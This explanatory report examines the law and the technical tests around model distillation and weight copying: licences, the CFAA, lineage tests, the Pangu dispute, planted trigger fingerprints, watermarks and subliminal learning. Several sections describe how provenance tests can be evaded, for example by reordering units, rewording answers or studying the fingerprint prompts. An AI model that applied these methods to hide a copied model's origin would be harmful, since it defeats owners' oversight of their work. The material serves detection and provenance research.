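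Contract remedies usually address the broken promise rather than the finished model. A court can award damages and order D's developer to stop querying T, but it is less likely to order the developer to withdraw D. In 2017, the appeals court refused SAS's request to stop World Programming from selling its product in the United States, partly because damages were an adequate remedy. A later order blocked sales to new American customers, but only until World Programming paid. T's owner could add a term requiring the deletion of any resulting model, but that term would not bind a stranger who had downloaded D.

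### Licences that define a student as a derivative

Developers who publish their weights can't monitor how people use them, so some have put rules about distillation into their licences. These rules differ a good deal.

| Licence | Treatment of a student model |
|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M, a family of licences from 2022 | A derivative includes a model made by "transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, activations or output" |
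| Google's earlier Gemma terms | Nearly the same definition, which covers training on synthetic data from Gemma |
| Meta's Llama 2 licence (2023) | Forbids using outputs "to improve any other large language model" except Llama 2 and its derivatives |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 licence (2024) | Allows it, but the name of a student that its developer distributes must begin with "Llama" |

Under OpenRAIL-M and the earlier Gemma terms, the developer of a student model must pass on the original licence's restrictions, such as bans on certain harmful uses. Google dropped this approach in 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no clause on distillation. In 2025, DeepSeek had already expressly permitted distillation of its R1 model.

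The OpenRAIL-M definition depends on the developer's purpose as well as the model's origin. The developer must have transferred the patterns so that the new model would "perform similarly" to the old one. A student that turned out nothing like its teacher could therefore still be a derivative if its developer had aimed for similarity. F could never be one, however similar it was. It is debatable whether narrow models meet the purpose requirement. For example, the developer of the small model that learned from a GPT model to turn PDFs into clean text wanted it to match GPT only at that task.

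A licence can define a student model as a derivative, but that does not make it a derivative work under copyright law. If copyright protects the original weights, a licensee who breaks the licence's conditions may lose permission to copy them, and the owner can then sue for infringement. If copyright does not protect the weights, the definition binds only the people who agreed to it, as a contract. Someone who receives the student without a licence is then in much the same position as E's developer.

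### False accounts and evaded bans

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. Some courts had allowed claims against people who had access to a system but used it for a forbidden purpose, until the Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had accepted money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was entitled to search. The Court held that he had not broken the Act, because it depends on whether he could enter that part of the system, not on why he did. Sokhansanj concludes that an ordinary breach of the terms of service generally does not violate the Act. If D's developer used one account in its own name, it probably committed no offence under the Act.

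Evading a ban is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for California held that Power Ventures had broken the Act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. The same court was later more lenient toward a company that collected LinkedIn profiles, but anyone could see those profiles without logging in. T requires an account, so a distiller who returns under a new name after a ban looks more like Power Ventures.

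Accounts opened under false names before any ban fall between these cases. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a state website to reach protected records. A distiller who uses stolen logins does much the same. A distiller who applies as an invented customer gets the account by lying, but then logs in with details that T's owner issued for it. T's owner would argue that it authorised only the person described in the application. This argument is stronger if the owner checks identities, or excludes customers from certain countries, than if it accepts any email address.

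OpenEvidence, whose chatbot was meant for medical professionals, accused Doximity's staff of using doctors' identification numbers to get in, which Doximity denied. Judge Stearns ruled in January 2026 that OpenEvidence's claims could go ahead, including the one under the Act, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*). At that stage a judge only decides whether the allegations would be unlawful if true, and the case settled before OpenEvidence had to prove them.

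E's developer has little to fear from the Act unless it took part in the reseller's scheme, because it never accessed T's computers.

The Act's remedies also focus on access. A company can sue if it lost at least $5,000 in a year. That loss can include costs such as investigating the intrusion and repairing the system, but not the value of what the intruder learned. A court can forbid further access. After a criminal conviction, the government can confiscate property derived from the proceeds of the crime, and a prosecutor could try to argue that this includes a model trained on the answers. That would be a new use of the provision, and the model would go to the government, not to T's owner.

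### Is this a gap in the law?

T's owner may therefore have no good claim against E's developer in the United States, even if E learned everything it knows about tax or programming from T. A broad unfair competition law could fill the gap, as it did for stolen parameters in the Douyin case in China. American claims of this kind often face preemption. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) reports that a New York court confirmed that the Copyright Act overrides unjust enrichment claims over the training of language models. A publisher brought that suit against an AI company, but a laboratory that sued over distillation could face the same objection.

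Guan considers current law inadequate for both sides. He argues that its uncertainty discourages investment in frontier research and lets established companies threaten rivals with unpredictable lawsuits. His proposed law would make it legal to reverse-engineer publicly available outputs in good faith and would protect non-commercial research. Companies that directly clone protected weights for commercial use would have to pay a levy under a short-term compulsory licence.

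Sokhansanj objects to the word "theft" partly because it implies that the laboratories own something the law has never given them. He worries that if prosecutors start treating distillation as trade secret theft by foreign companies, the idea will spread to private lawsuits and new legislation. He would rather pursue false accounts and ban evasion, and help laboratories share information about them. He also points out that the laboratories built their own models on published research, open-source software and other people's writing.

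Neither author wants to give laboratories a lasting monopoly over their models' output. They differ mainly on whether a company that copies a model commercially should have to pay for it. Guan's levy would be easy to apply to A, whose maker took the whole file, but hard to apply to D or E, because someone would have to decide how much of T's value had passed into a model with none of T's weights.

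Sokhansanj's approach is easier to enforce, because a court can determine whether somebody lied to open an account without measuring what a student learned. But it does little about E, since a developer can buy the answers from resellers and leave them with all the legal risk. Extending liability to buyers who knew how the reseller got the answers would deal with the worst cases without turning every chatbot answer into property. A developer who had no reason to suspect anything would still not be liable, and T's owner would have to show that the answers had gone into the model.

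## Can tests show that one model's weights descend from another's?

Researchers who have both sets of weights can usually tell whether one language model started out as the other, even after heavy retraining. They make more mistakes if they have only the suspected copy's answers. Both methods are tests of lineage, so they could expose the theft behind A, B and C. They would not link D or E to T, because D and E started from the weights of a different base model. Showing that D trained on T's answers takes other methods.

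### Comparing the weights

The simplest test is to subtract one model's weights from the other's, position by position. Every difference is zero for A, and the differences are usually small for B. Two models that started from separate random weights do not match this closely.

C defeats this test, and a network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show why. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's value by an outgoing weight and adds the results to get the output. In T, an input of (1, 1) gives the first unit a value of 2 − 1 = 1 and the second a value of 1 + 4 = 5, so the output is 3 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 28.

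| | First unit: incoming; outgoing | Second unit: incoming; outgoing | Output for (1, 1) | Average difference from T's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | (2, −1); 3 | (1, 4); 5 | 28 | 0 |
| B | (2.1, −0.9); 2.9 | (1, 4.1); 5 | 28.98 | 0.07 |
| C | (1, 4); 5 | (2, −1); 3 | 28 | 2.67 |

C's maker has swapped the two units. C gives the same output as T for every input, yet this measure makes it look unrelated to T. B behaves slightly differently from T but looks closely related to it.

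One remedy is to measure something that reordering cannot change. In the example, the tester could multiply each unit's incoming weights by its outgoing weight and add up the results. For T, the total is 3 × (2, −1) + 5 × (1, 4) = (11, 17). C has the same two terms in the opposite order, so its total is also (11, 17). The total for B is (11.09, 17.89).

HuRef, a method from 2024, works on this principle. It multiplies certain tables of weights together within each model and compares the products, as *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains. REEF, from 2025, runs the same inputs through both models and compares their internal activity in a way that also ignores the order of the units.

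Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, tested HuRef and REEF on LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs, HuRef identified 94.3% of the related pairs and REEF identified 63.4%. Their own newer method, MDIR, identified all of them. Zhu and colleagues also found ways to change a model's weights without changing its output and without HuRef detecting the relationship.

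### From a score to a p-value

A similarity of 0.9 means little until one knows how often unrelated models score that high. Statisticians express this as a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the models are in fact unrelated. Zhu and colleagues found a way to calculate an exact p-value from just the two models. It takes four steps:

1. Assume that the two models started training from separately chosen random weights.
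2. Make 99 copies of the first model, each with its hidden units in a new random order. On this assumption, every copy was as likely to come out of training as the original was, because random starting weights favour no particular order and standard training methods treat all units alike.
3. Measure how similar the second model is to the original and to each copy.
4. Rank the 100 results. If the models are unrelated, the original is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If it comes first, the p-value is 1 in 100.

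Getting a p-value below 0.01 requires more copies, which take more computing. A faster version of the test pairs each hidden unit in the first model with the most similar unit in the second, then checks whether paired units have the same position in both models. In unrelated models the pairing is random, so in a layer of normal size the positions would almost never all match by chance. The test calculates a p-value for each layer from how closely the positions match, then combines the p-values.

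The team applied its tests to 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 through an intermediate model. By the team's count, 750 billion tokens of further training separate Llemma from Llama 2, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

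This version would still miss C, because it checks whether the units line up in their original order. The team's second test allows for reordering. In Llama-type models, each hidden unit in the relevant part of a layer has two sets of incoming weights, and as far as the team can tell, anyone who reorders the units must move both sets together or change the output. The test therefore matches one model's units to the other's twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. If the models are related, the matchings still agree after reordering, because it affects both equally.

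The second test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread out as true p-values would be. Every related pair scored about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less, the limit of what ordinary software can represent. The test can also examine parts of a model, and it identified which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to start each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Because a developer can copy some layers and not others, the answer to "is it a copy?" may differ from layer to layer.

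Zhang and Goldstein get their p-value from the embeddings, the row of numbers with which a model represents each token. They look for the reordering that best aligns the two models' embeddings and score the alignment with a number *s*, which can be at most *d*, the length of a row. The p-value is

$$p = d!\; e^{-s^2/2}$$

The factor *d*! accounts for the method's search through every possible ordering. With *d* at 4,096, a common value for models of about 8 billion parameters, the formula falls below 1 when *s* reaches about 245, or 6% of its maximum. When *s* is 300, the formula gives about 10⁻⁶⁵⁰⁰. This is why the method can still find a relationship after someone has trained the model on trillions of additional tokens.

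Such tiny numbers rule out coincidence but not other explanations. If two companies fine-tune the same open model, their products will test as related even though neither company took anything from the other. Zhang and Goldstein also count two models as related if they began from the same random weights and were then trained entirely separately, which could happen if two teams ran the same public code with its default settings. The tests don't show which model came first, so T's owner would have to establish the order from dates and records, and would also have to rule out a common ancestor.

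D and E count as unrelated to T because Zhu and colleagues define a student model as independent of its teacher if the two started from different random weights, even if the student learned everything else from the teacher's outputs.

### The dispute over Pangu

A public accusation in July 2025 rested on a much cruder statistic. On 30 June the Chinese company Huawei had released Pangu Pro MoE, an open model with 72 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which the model uses only some of its blocks of weights for each token. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), argued that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model by its rival Alibaba, rather than training it from scratch. Developers call it upcycling when they copy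 a small model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model and continue training.

The statistic uses the attention weights, which let a model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Each layer has four tables of these weights. Yoon and colleagues calculated each table's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its numbers are spread. This gives four curves of 48 points each for a model with 48 layers, such as Qwen2.5-14B. They then rescaled the two models' curves and calculated the correlation between them, where 1 means an identical shape. Reordering the numbers in a table doesn't change their spread, so the statistic would still work despite the disguise used for C.

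The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models in the comparison scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper also showed that the curves of a known upcycled model, Qwen1.5-MoE, still resembled those of the model its developers started from.

Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation the next day, saying Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers had also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the business site TMTPost. Huawei said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes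 Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, according to The Decoder.

The copyright line is weak evidence, because a company can reuse another's code to run a model it trained itself. The correlation is better evidence, but it has several problems. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so 48 points on a smooth curve contain much less information than 48 independent measurements, and high correlations arise more easily than the usual formulas assume. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the curves reflect a model's architecture as well as its training history, so two teams with similar designs and methods might get similar curves without sharing weights. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, not far below the score for Pangu. The paper is also careless in places. It puts Pangu's training at 13 trillion tokens in one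 passage and 15 trillion in another, and it suggests without evidence that Huawei's engineers probably knew of misconduct.

However, when Zhang and Goldstein ran the statistic on LeaFBench, it caught 99.2% of related pairs at a false alarm rate of 1%, which is better than HuRef. So the unusually high correlation between the two models gave good reason for suspicion, and Huawei's denial did not explain it. But the correlation does not come with a p-value. Both models' weights are public, so a test that matches individual units could be run, and it would be much stronger evidence either way.

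### When the tester can only ask questions

A thief who sells the use of a stolen model has no reason to hand over the weights, so T's owner may have access only to its answers. Zhu and colleagues found that comparing two models' predictions on the same text is an unreliable test of descent. CodeLlama, a fine-tuned Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than two separately trained models did. Better tests look for behaviour that a descendant would share and an unrelated model would not.

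*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions. A model given four options must pick one, so it in effect divides all possible questions into four regions, one for each option. Fine-tuning moves the boundaries between these regions, but a question far from any boundary tends to stay in the same region.

To build a fingerprint, Stemma asks the source model 3,000 exam questions and keeps 40. It keeps only questions that the source gets wrong, since any competent model may give the right answer. The source must also choose the same wrong option by a clear margin in whatever order the options appear, and an unrelated model must usually choose a different option. The suspect model then answers each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and its score is the share of the 160 replies that repeat the source's mistake.

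In one illustration, the source model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Its instruction-tuned version, which Alibaba had trained further to follow requests, made the same choice as the source on 39 of the 40 selected questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which was trained separately, matched the source on 10, about as many as random guessing would. On 40 questions picked at random, the two models matched the source on 32 and 21, so most of the gap between them on the selected questions came from how those questions were chosen.

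*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a computer search to find about 300 unusual prompts. For each prompt, the source model is almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two words, but slightly favors one. These near-ties differ from model to model, so a suspect model that favors the same word on most of the prompts probably descends from the source. The tester sets the passing score by running the prompts on models known to be unrelated.

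The third approach is named after the palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of older writing show through the new. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that language models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. The tester takes a sample of T's training texts, finds the probability that the suspect gives to each, and checks whether it rises with the text's position in T's training. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so its order is random and a model unrelated to T should show no such trend.

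The three approaches need different kinds of access, and their published results are not directly comparable. (Quantisation, which appears in the table, means storing a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory.)

| | Stemma | Prompt injection | Training order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the source | Its token probabilities | All its weights | Its training data, in order |
| Access to the suspect | Text only | Text, or preferably token probabilities | Token probabilities, or estimates of them from text |
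| Models tested | 56 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, in 770 pairs | Five base models, with 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantised versions | About 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo |
| Related models caught | 87.8% | With text only, 87–96% of fine-tuned and 81–98% of quantised versions, depending on the base model | p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six |
| Unrelated models flagged | 1%, set by the threshold | At most 1.5% | Set by the p-value the tester requires |

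Stemma's 56 models included fine-tuned, merged and quantised ones. It still identified 93.5% of related pairs, at the same false alarm rate, when the suspects ran with different hidden instructions, search tools and sampling settings. One of the benchmark's distilled models is a Mistral model trained on the output of a DeepSeek model, and Zhang and colleagues count it as a relative of Mistral. Likewise, a successful test of D would identify D's base model, not T.

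The results for prompt injection are harder to judge. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on their own benchmark, it performed close to random guessing, catching only 7.1% of related pairs at a 1% false alarm rate. They attribute this to differences in prompt format, since they built many of the fingerprints from raw text but tested suspect models in a chat format. But the method caught only 14.3% even when the source was also a chat model. Hu and colleagues found that one older rival method wrongly flagged about half of the unrelated models. Each team's method did best in its own experiments, so an independent comparison would be more convincing than either result.

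The training-order test has the firmest statistical basis, because its p-value depends only on the shuffling. Its weakness is that the effect is tiny, with correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1. For a correlation *r* over *n* texts, the strength of the evidence in standard deviations is roughly

$$z \approx r\sqrt{n}$$

A p-value of 10⁻⁸ requires a *z* of about 5.6. To reach that, the tester needs about 3,100 texts if *r* is 0.1 and about 310,000 if it is 0.01. At 64 tokens per text, the length the team used, that is about 200,000 or 20 million tokens. Subtracting an unrelated model's results on the same texts removes much of the noise, and it cut the text needed to about a tenth.

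Kuditipudi and colleagues have already used the method to correct the public record on Pythia-2.8b-deduped, an EleutherAI model that researchers often use to study training. According to its documentation, its developers trained it on a dataset with the duplicates removed, but the test showed that its memory matched the order of the dataset that still had duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

Few outsiders could run this test on a commercial model, since companies rarely publish their training data, let alone its order. T's owner could run the test privately using its own records, but it would have to disclose some of them to convince anyone else. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of only a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

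Attempts to hide a model's origin have had mixed success in experiments. Hu and colleagues simulated attackers who could escape detection completely if they knew the exact fingerprint prompts, but nearly all the models remained detectable if the attackers knew only the general method. Of the Pythia versions that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested, the three with the weakest results had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, which would make them much less worth stealing. The weight test that allows for reordering still worked after Zhu and colleagues replaced individual layers and retrained them from scratch. Zhang and colleagues did not test Stemma against deliberate evasion, and they warn that a suspect model's developer could prepare for questions from a public exam set.

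### Planted fingerprints

An owner can put a fingerprint into a model before release, usually by training it to give a particular strange reply to a secret prompt, or trigger. If the reply is a random string of 40 zeros and ones, an unrelated model would produce it by chance about once in a trillion tries. The test requires only the suspect model's text output, and the result is easy to explain to a judge.

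This method only works for models that the owner has marked in advance, so it can't help with one that is already public. Hu and colleagues add that marking a model can make it slightly worse. Heavy retraining may also erase the response to the trigger, which Yoon and colleagues give as a reason to measure the weights instead. The owner has to keep the trigger secret until making an accusation, and after that it is of little use against anyone else. T's trigger would probably not work on D, because D could have learned the reply only if its developer happened to send T the secret prompt while collecting answers.

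Sometimes a model has a fingerprint that nobody planted. Zhang and Goldstein describe a 2024 case involving two models that work with images, Llama3-V and MiniCPM. Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese characters from oracle bones, a rare skill for which MiniCPM had special training data, and this was the evidence that Llama3-V descended from MiniCPM. A rare skill like this is stronger evidence than general similarity, but only if nobody else had access to the same data.

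### Which model is the parent?

In lineage tests, a model's parent is the model that supplied its starting weights. This definition leaves out what a model learns from another model's answers. DeepSeek, for example, took several Qwen and Llama models and trained them further on answers from R1, its reasoning model. By weights, the parents of the resulting models are Qwen and Llama, even though the reasoning ability they are known for came from training on R1's answers.

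In *TokenPrint* (August 2026), Wu, Zhao and Chen tried to recover the parents of five of these models from their behaviour. Their method gives each model 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and records the model's 20 most probable next tokens for each. The similarity of two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged over all the sentences. The main version uses the predictions from just before the model's last layers finish, which requires the weights. A version that uses only the top five tokens of the final output works nearly as well.

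For each of the five distilled models, Wu and colleagues ranked 33 possible parents. The documented base model came first once and second four times, behind a close relative such as its instruction-tuned version or another R1 distillation. When the team removed the documented base model from the list, another model from the same developer came first in all five cases. A high ranking can therefore indicate the right family without identifying the parent, or even showing that the parent is on the list.

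The more surprising result came from comparing kinds of relationship:

| Relationship | Pairs | Similarity | Roughly how many of the 20 tokens match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training on identical data | 3 | 0.48 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 11 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 7 |

By this measure, models that share training data but no weights are more alike than models that share weights. This finding is tentative because each of the top two rows has only three pairs, and the gap nearly disappears (0.35 against 0.33) after correcting for tokens that two models would have in common on any sentence. The three fine-tuned models are also R1 distillations, which were retrained unusually heavily. They scored about 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29, so one model raises the average considerably. Two Qwen models with ordinary instruction tuning scored 0.81 and 0.76 against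 their bases, far above any pair that shared only data.

Shared training data itself seems to raise similarity scores. Wu and colleagues also compared Pythia with models that three projects had trained on the same large text collection, the Pile. Those projects used different software and, in some cases, a different architecture or way of dividing text into tokens. After the correction for shared vocabulary, these pairs scored between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with 0.15 for pairs with no known connection. The similarity appeared within the first 1% of training, before the models could answer the factual questions.

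This matters for F, the independent suspect. If its developer trained it on much the same public text as T's owner used, F could resemble T more closely than a heavily retrained descendant of T does. A test that cannot distinguish shared training text from shared weights would then flag F as a descendant of T, even though copyright law excuses independent creation. Wu and colleagues recommend using their scores to decide which models to investigate further, not to prove how a developer trained a model.

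Models can behave alike without having similar weights. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data, and the models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. They ran four lineage tests at each of four stages of training, and the lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many tests. If a query test pointed to F, the best defence for F's developer would therefore be to let a neutral expert compare the weights. The developer of C, which gives the same answers as T, would have good reason to refuse such a comparison.

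## Can anyone prove that a model was trained on another model's answers?

T's owner can prove this if they hid a statistical mark in T's answers before D's developer collected them. Without a mark, the evidence is much weaker, at least for language models. D and E have none of T's weights, so a lineage test would only identify their base model. T influenced them by making some words slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, and that influence is mixed with everything else they learned.

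### Green lists

A mark is easier to look for than a general resemblance because T's owner chooses the pattern. The best-known method is a watermark that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. As Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, it changes how T picks each token:

1. The software feeds the last few tokens and a secret key into a hash function, a formula whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The output selects a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, often half, as the "green list" for that position.
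2. The software adds a number δ to the logit of every green token.
3. T picks the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

The green list depends on the preceding tokens, so no word is green everywhere. If δ is 2, the adjustment multiplies the odds of a green token by e², or about 7.4. This raises a 50% chance of a green token to 88%, but it lowers a 99% chance of a particular red token only to 93%. The watermark therefore shows up mostly where T gave several words a substantial probability, and a short factual answer contains little of it.

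Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. If *g* of its *n* tokens are green, the *z*-score gives the distance from the expected number in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma n}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)n}}$$

If γ is 0.5, a 1,000-token text written without the key should have about 500 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 15.8. If 560 are green, *z* is 60/15.8, or about 3.8. At least that many would occur by chance in about one in 14,000 such texts.

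### From the answers to the student

This count shows whether T wrote a text. T's owner wants to know whether D learned from such texts, and D's own answers might contain only a trace of the pattern. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues showed that a student trained on watermarked answers picks up a diluted version of the watermark. D learns, without seeing the key or the lists, that certain words follow certain pairs of words unusually often, as it would learn any other pattern in its training text.

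To look for this, the tester gives D many passages, each ending in a different pair of tokens, and measures how much probability D puts on green tokens next. If D's weights are private, the tester can have D pick one token after each passage and count the green ones. A model whose predictions have nothing to do with the key should average γ. For an average of $\bar g$ over *n* passages, Xu and colleagues derive a cautious p-value:

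$$p = e^{-2n(\bar g-\gamma)^2}$$

If D puts 56% of its probability on green tokens, the tester needs about 1,900 passages to reach a p-value of one in a million. At 51%, the tester needs about 69,000, which is still a manageable number of queries, so even a faint watermark can provide strong evidence.

The owner must be able to show that it chose the key before the test. Someone who tries a million keys on a model that wasn't trained on the owner's answers should expect to find one with a p-value of about one in a million.

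A positive result means that text marked with T's key influenced D, directly or through another model. It doesn't show who collected the text. E would test positive as easily as D, even though E's developer never had an account. F could too, if its developer had scraped enough web pages containing T's answers.

### Marks that a student will learn

An ordinary watermark gives every green token the same boost, including words that would make no sense in the sentence. This can spoil T's answers without teaching D much. Antidistillation fingerprinting, which Xu and colleagues introduced in February 2026, tries to put the boost where a student is most likely to learn from it. The owner doesn't know what D will be, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy student, as a stand-in. At each position:

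1. The software works out the green list as before.
2. It runs the proxy on the same text to get the proxy's probability for every token, $q_t$.
3. It adds up the proxy's probabilities for the green tokens. Call the total *L*.
4. It gives each green token a score of $q_t(1-L)$ and each red token a score of $-q_tL$.
5. It multiplies the scores by a strength λ, adds them to T's logits and picks the next token.

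The score estimates how much the proxy's preference for green tokens would grow if it trained on that token. Calculating the growth exactly would take a separate computation for every token in the vocabulary. The team avoids those computations by assuming that training can shift every token's logit about equally easily, and proves that the assumption holds exactly if training changes only the proxy's final layer.

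Suppose T is explaining some arithmetic and the proxy considers four words possible. The two green ones have a total probability of 0.32.

| Next word | List | Proxy's probability | Ordinary watermark's boost | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| total | Red | 0.60 | 0 | −0.192 |
| sum | Green | 0.30 | 1 | 0.204 |
| answer | Red | 0.08 | 0 | −0.026 |
| purple | Green | 0.02 | 1 | 0.014 |

The ordinary watermark promotes "purple" as much as "sum". The new method promotes "sum" 15 times as much and pushes down "total", the red word the proxy was most likely to use.

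The team tested the method on 7,473 school maths problems from GSM8K, 8,192 conversations from OASST1 and 674 short programming tasks from MBPP. The teachers had about 7 billion parameters, and the proxies and students about 3 billion. In each area, one student was the same model as the proxy and another was a Llama model that the proxy did not resemble. At the same answer quality, the new method gave stronger evidence than the ordinary watermark in all three areas, with both kinds of student. When the student matched the proxy, the fingerprint barely reduced the student's accuracy in maths, so a distiller would be less likely to notice it.

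In one comparison on GSM8K, with the teacher's accuracy held equal, the p-value was 0.01 for the new method and 0.09 for the old one. Neither would justify an accusation, because an owner who tested 50 innocent models and accused any with a p-value below 0.01 would have about a 40% chance of accusing at least one of them. But p-values depend on the number of passages used, and according to the formula, ten times as many passages with the same average would turn 0.01 into 10⁻²⁰ and 0.09 into about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. So the improvement matters most when the fingerprint is very faint or the tester can ask only a limited number of questions.

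The main drawback is that marking makes T's answers worse. In another experiment, the team set both methods so strong that the teacher solved only 52% of the GSM8K problems with the new method and 47% with the old. Xu and colleagues accept that no company wants to do this to ordinary customers, and expect companies to mark only their answers to requests they already suspect. D's training set would then contain both marked and unmarked answers. The evidence weakened as the marked share fell, and neither method worked well when that share was very small.

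This is a particular problem with E, because a reseller's logs may be mostly ordinary people's conversations, which T's owner would have had no reason to mark. A careful distiller could also have another model reword T's answers before training on them. That would probably remove much of the pattern, because the pattern is in the choice of words.

### Answers that nobody marked

If T's owner didn't mark anything, the tester has to rely on resemblance. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the tester has the student's weights but can only query the possible teachers. It also assumes that outsiders don't have the training data, so the tester has to make up the test inputs.

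For image classifiers, the method trains a generator to produce images that the student classifies with confidence. These images are likely to resemble the student's training data, so the teacher's influence is probably strongest on them. The tester shows them to the student and to each possible teacher, then names the teacher whose outputs are closest to the student's. For models that generate images, the tester leaves the prompt empty and compares the images the models produce.

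| Test | Possible teachers | Correct by guessing | Best rival method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 4 | 25% | 72% | 89% |
| ImageNet (larger photos) | 3 | 33% | 42% | 79% |
| Image generators | 3 | 33% | 83% | 100% |

(All the results are for 100 test inputs.)

These are good results for a hard problem, but the perfect score covers only ten students. The developers of three of them started by pruning blocks from the teacher. Those three inherited weights, so a lineage test might have identified them too.

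The multiple-choice format also hides the case of F, because the method always picks one of the candidates. Shi and colleagues did test a yes-or-no version on 30 pairs of image generators, 10 of which were real teacher-student pairs. With 50 test inputs, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 67% for always answering "no".

The method also needs the teacher's influence to be strong. The team varied how much of the training loss came from matching the teacher rather than the correct labels. When the teacher's share was below half, the student could be as close to an independent model of the same design as to its teacher, and the method failed. It might well also fail for a language model trained on T's answers and a lot of other text.

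Shi and colleagues tested only image models and describe language models as a next step. Language models may be harder to test, since *TokenPrint* found that models trained separately on the same public text can resemble each other closely. A test would have to tell whether D learned something from T or both learned it from the web.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

A 2025 experiment suggested that teacher models leave hidden traces that nobody planted. Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything else and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model then named cats as its favourite animal much more often than it had before. They called this subliminal learning.

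The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same model or a very similar one, and generally did not appear otherwise. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this. If two models have the same starting weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. This reasoning doesn't apply to unrelated models, where a slight bias in the choice of digits has no such connection with cats.

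Later work found that the effect is fragile even when the models share a base. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when the team fine-tuned all the weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

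The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before training, one Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its replies to questions about its preferences. After training on numbers from a teacher model told to love wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4%. That fell to 12.9% when the team removed the standard system prompt from the test. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation applies there, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

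T's owner therefore can't rely on subliminal learning as a built-in watermark. D and E started from a different base model than T, and the effect generally fails when the base models differ. If a hidden preference did pass from T to a suspect model, that would be a reason to check whether the two had a common ancestor, but lineage tests are a better way to find out.

### A chatbot that gives another's name

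F could introduce itself by T's name even if its developer never used T. People often suspect distillation when a chatbot says it is ChatGPT or Claude, because a student trained on thousands of T's answers may learn to give T's name. But web pages also contain many chatbot conversations, and a model trained on them may have learned that an AI asked for its name usually replies "ChatGPT".

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of models trained on T's answers give T's name when asked, and that 30% of other models do so because of web text. If a model gives T's name, the odds that it was trained on T's answers double. A probability of one in five, based on the developer's record alone, would rise to one in three.

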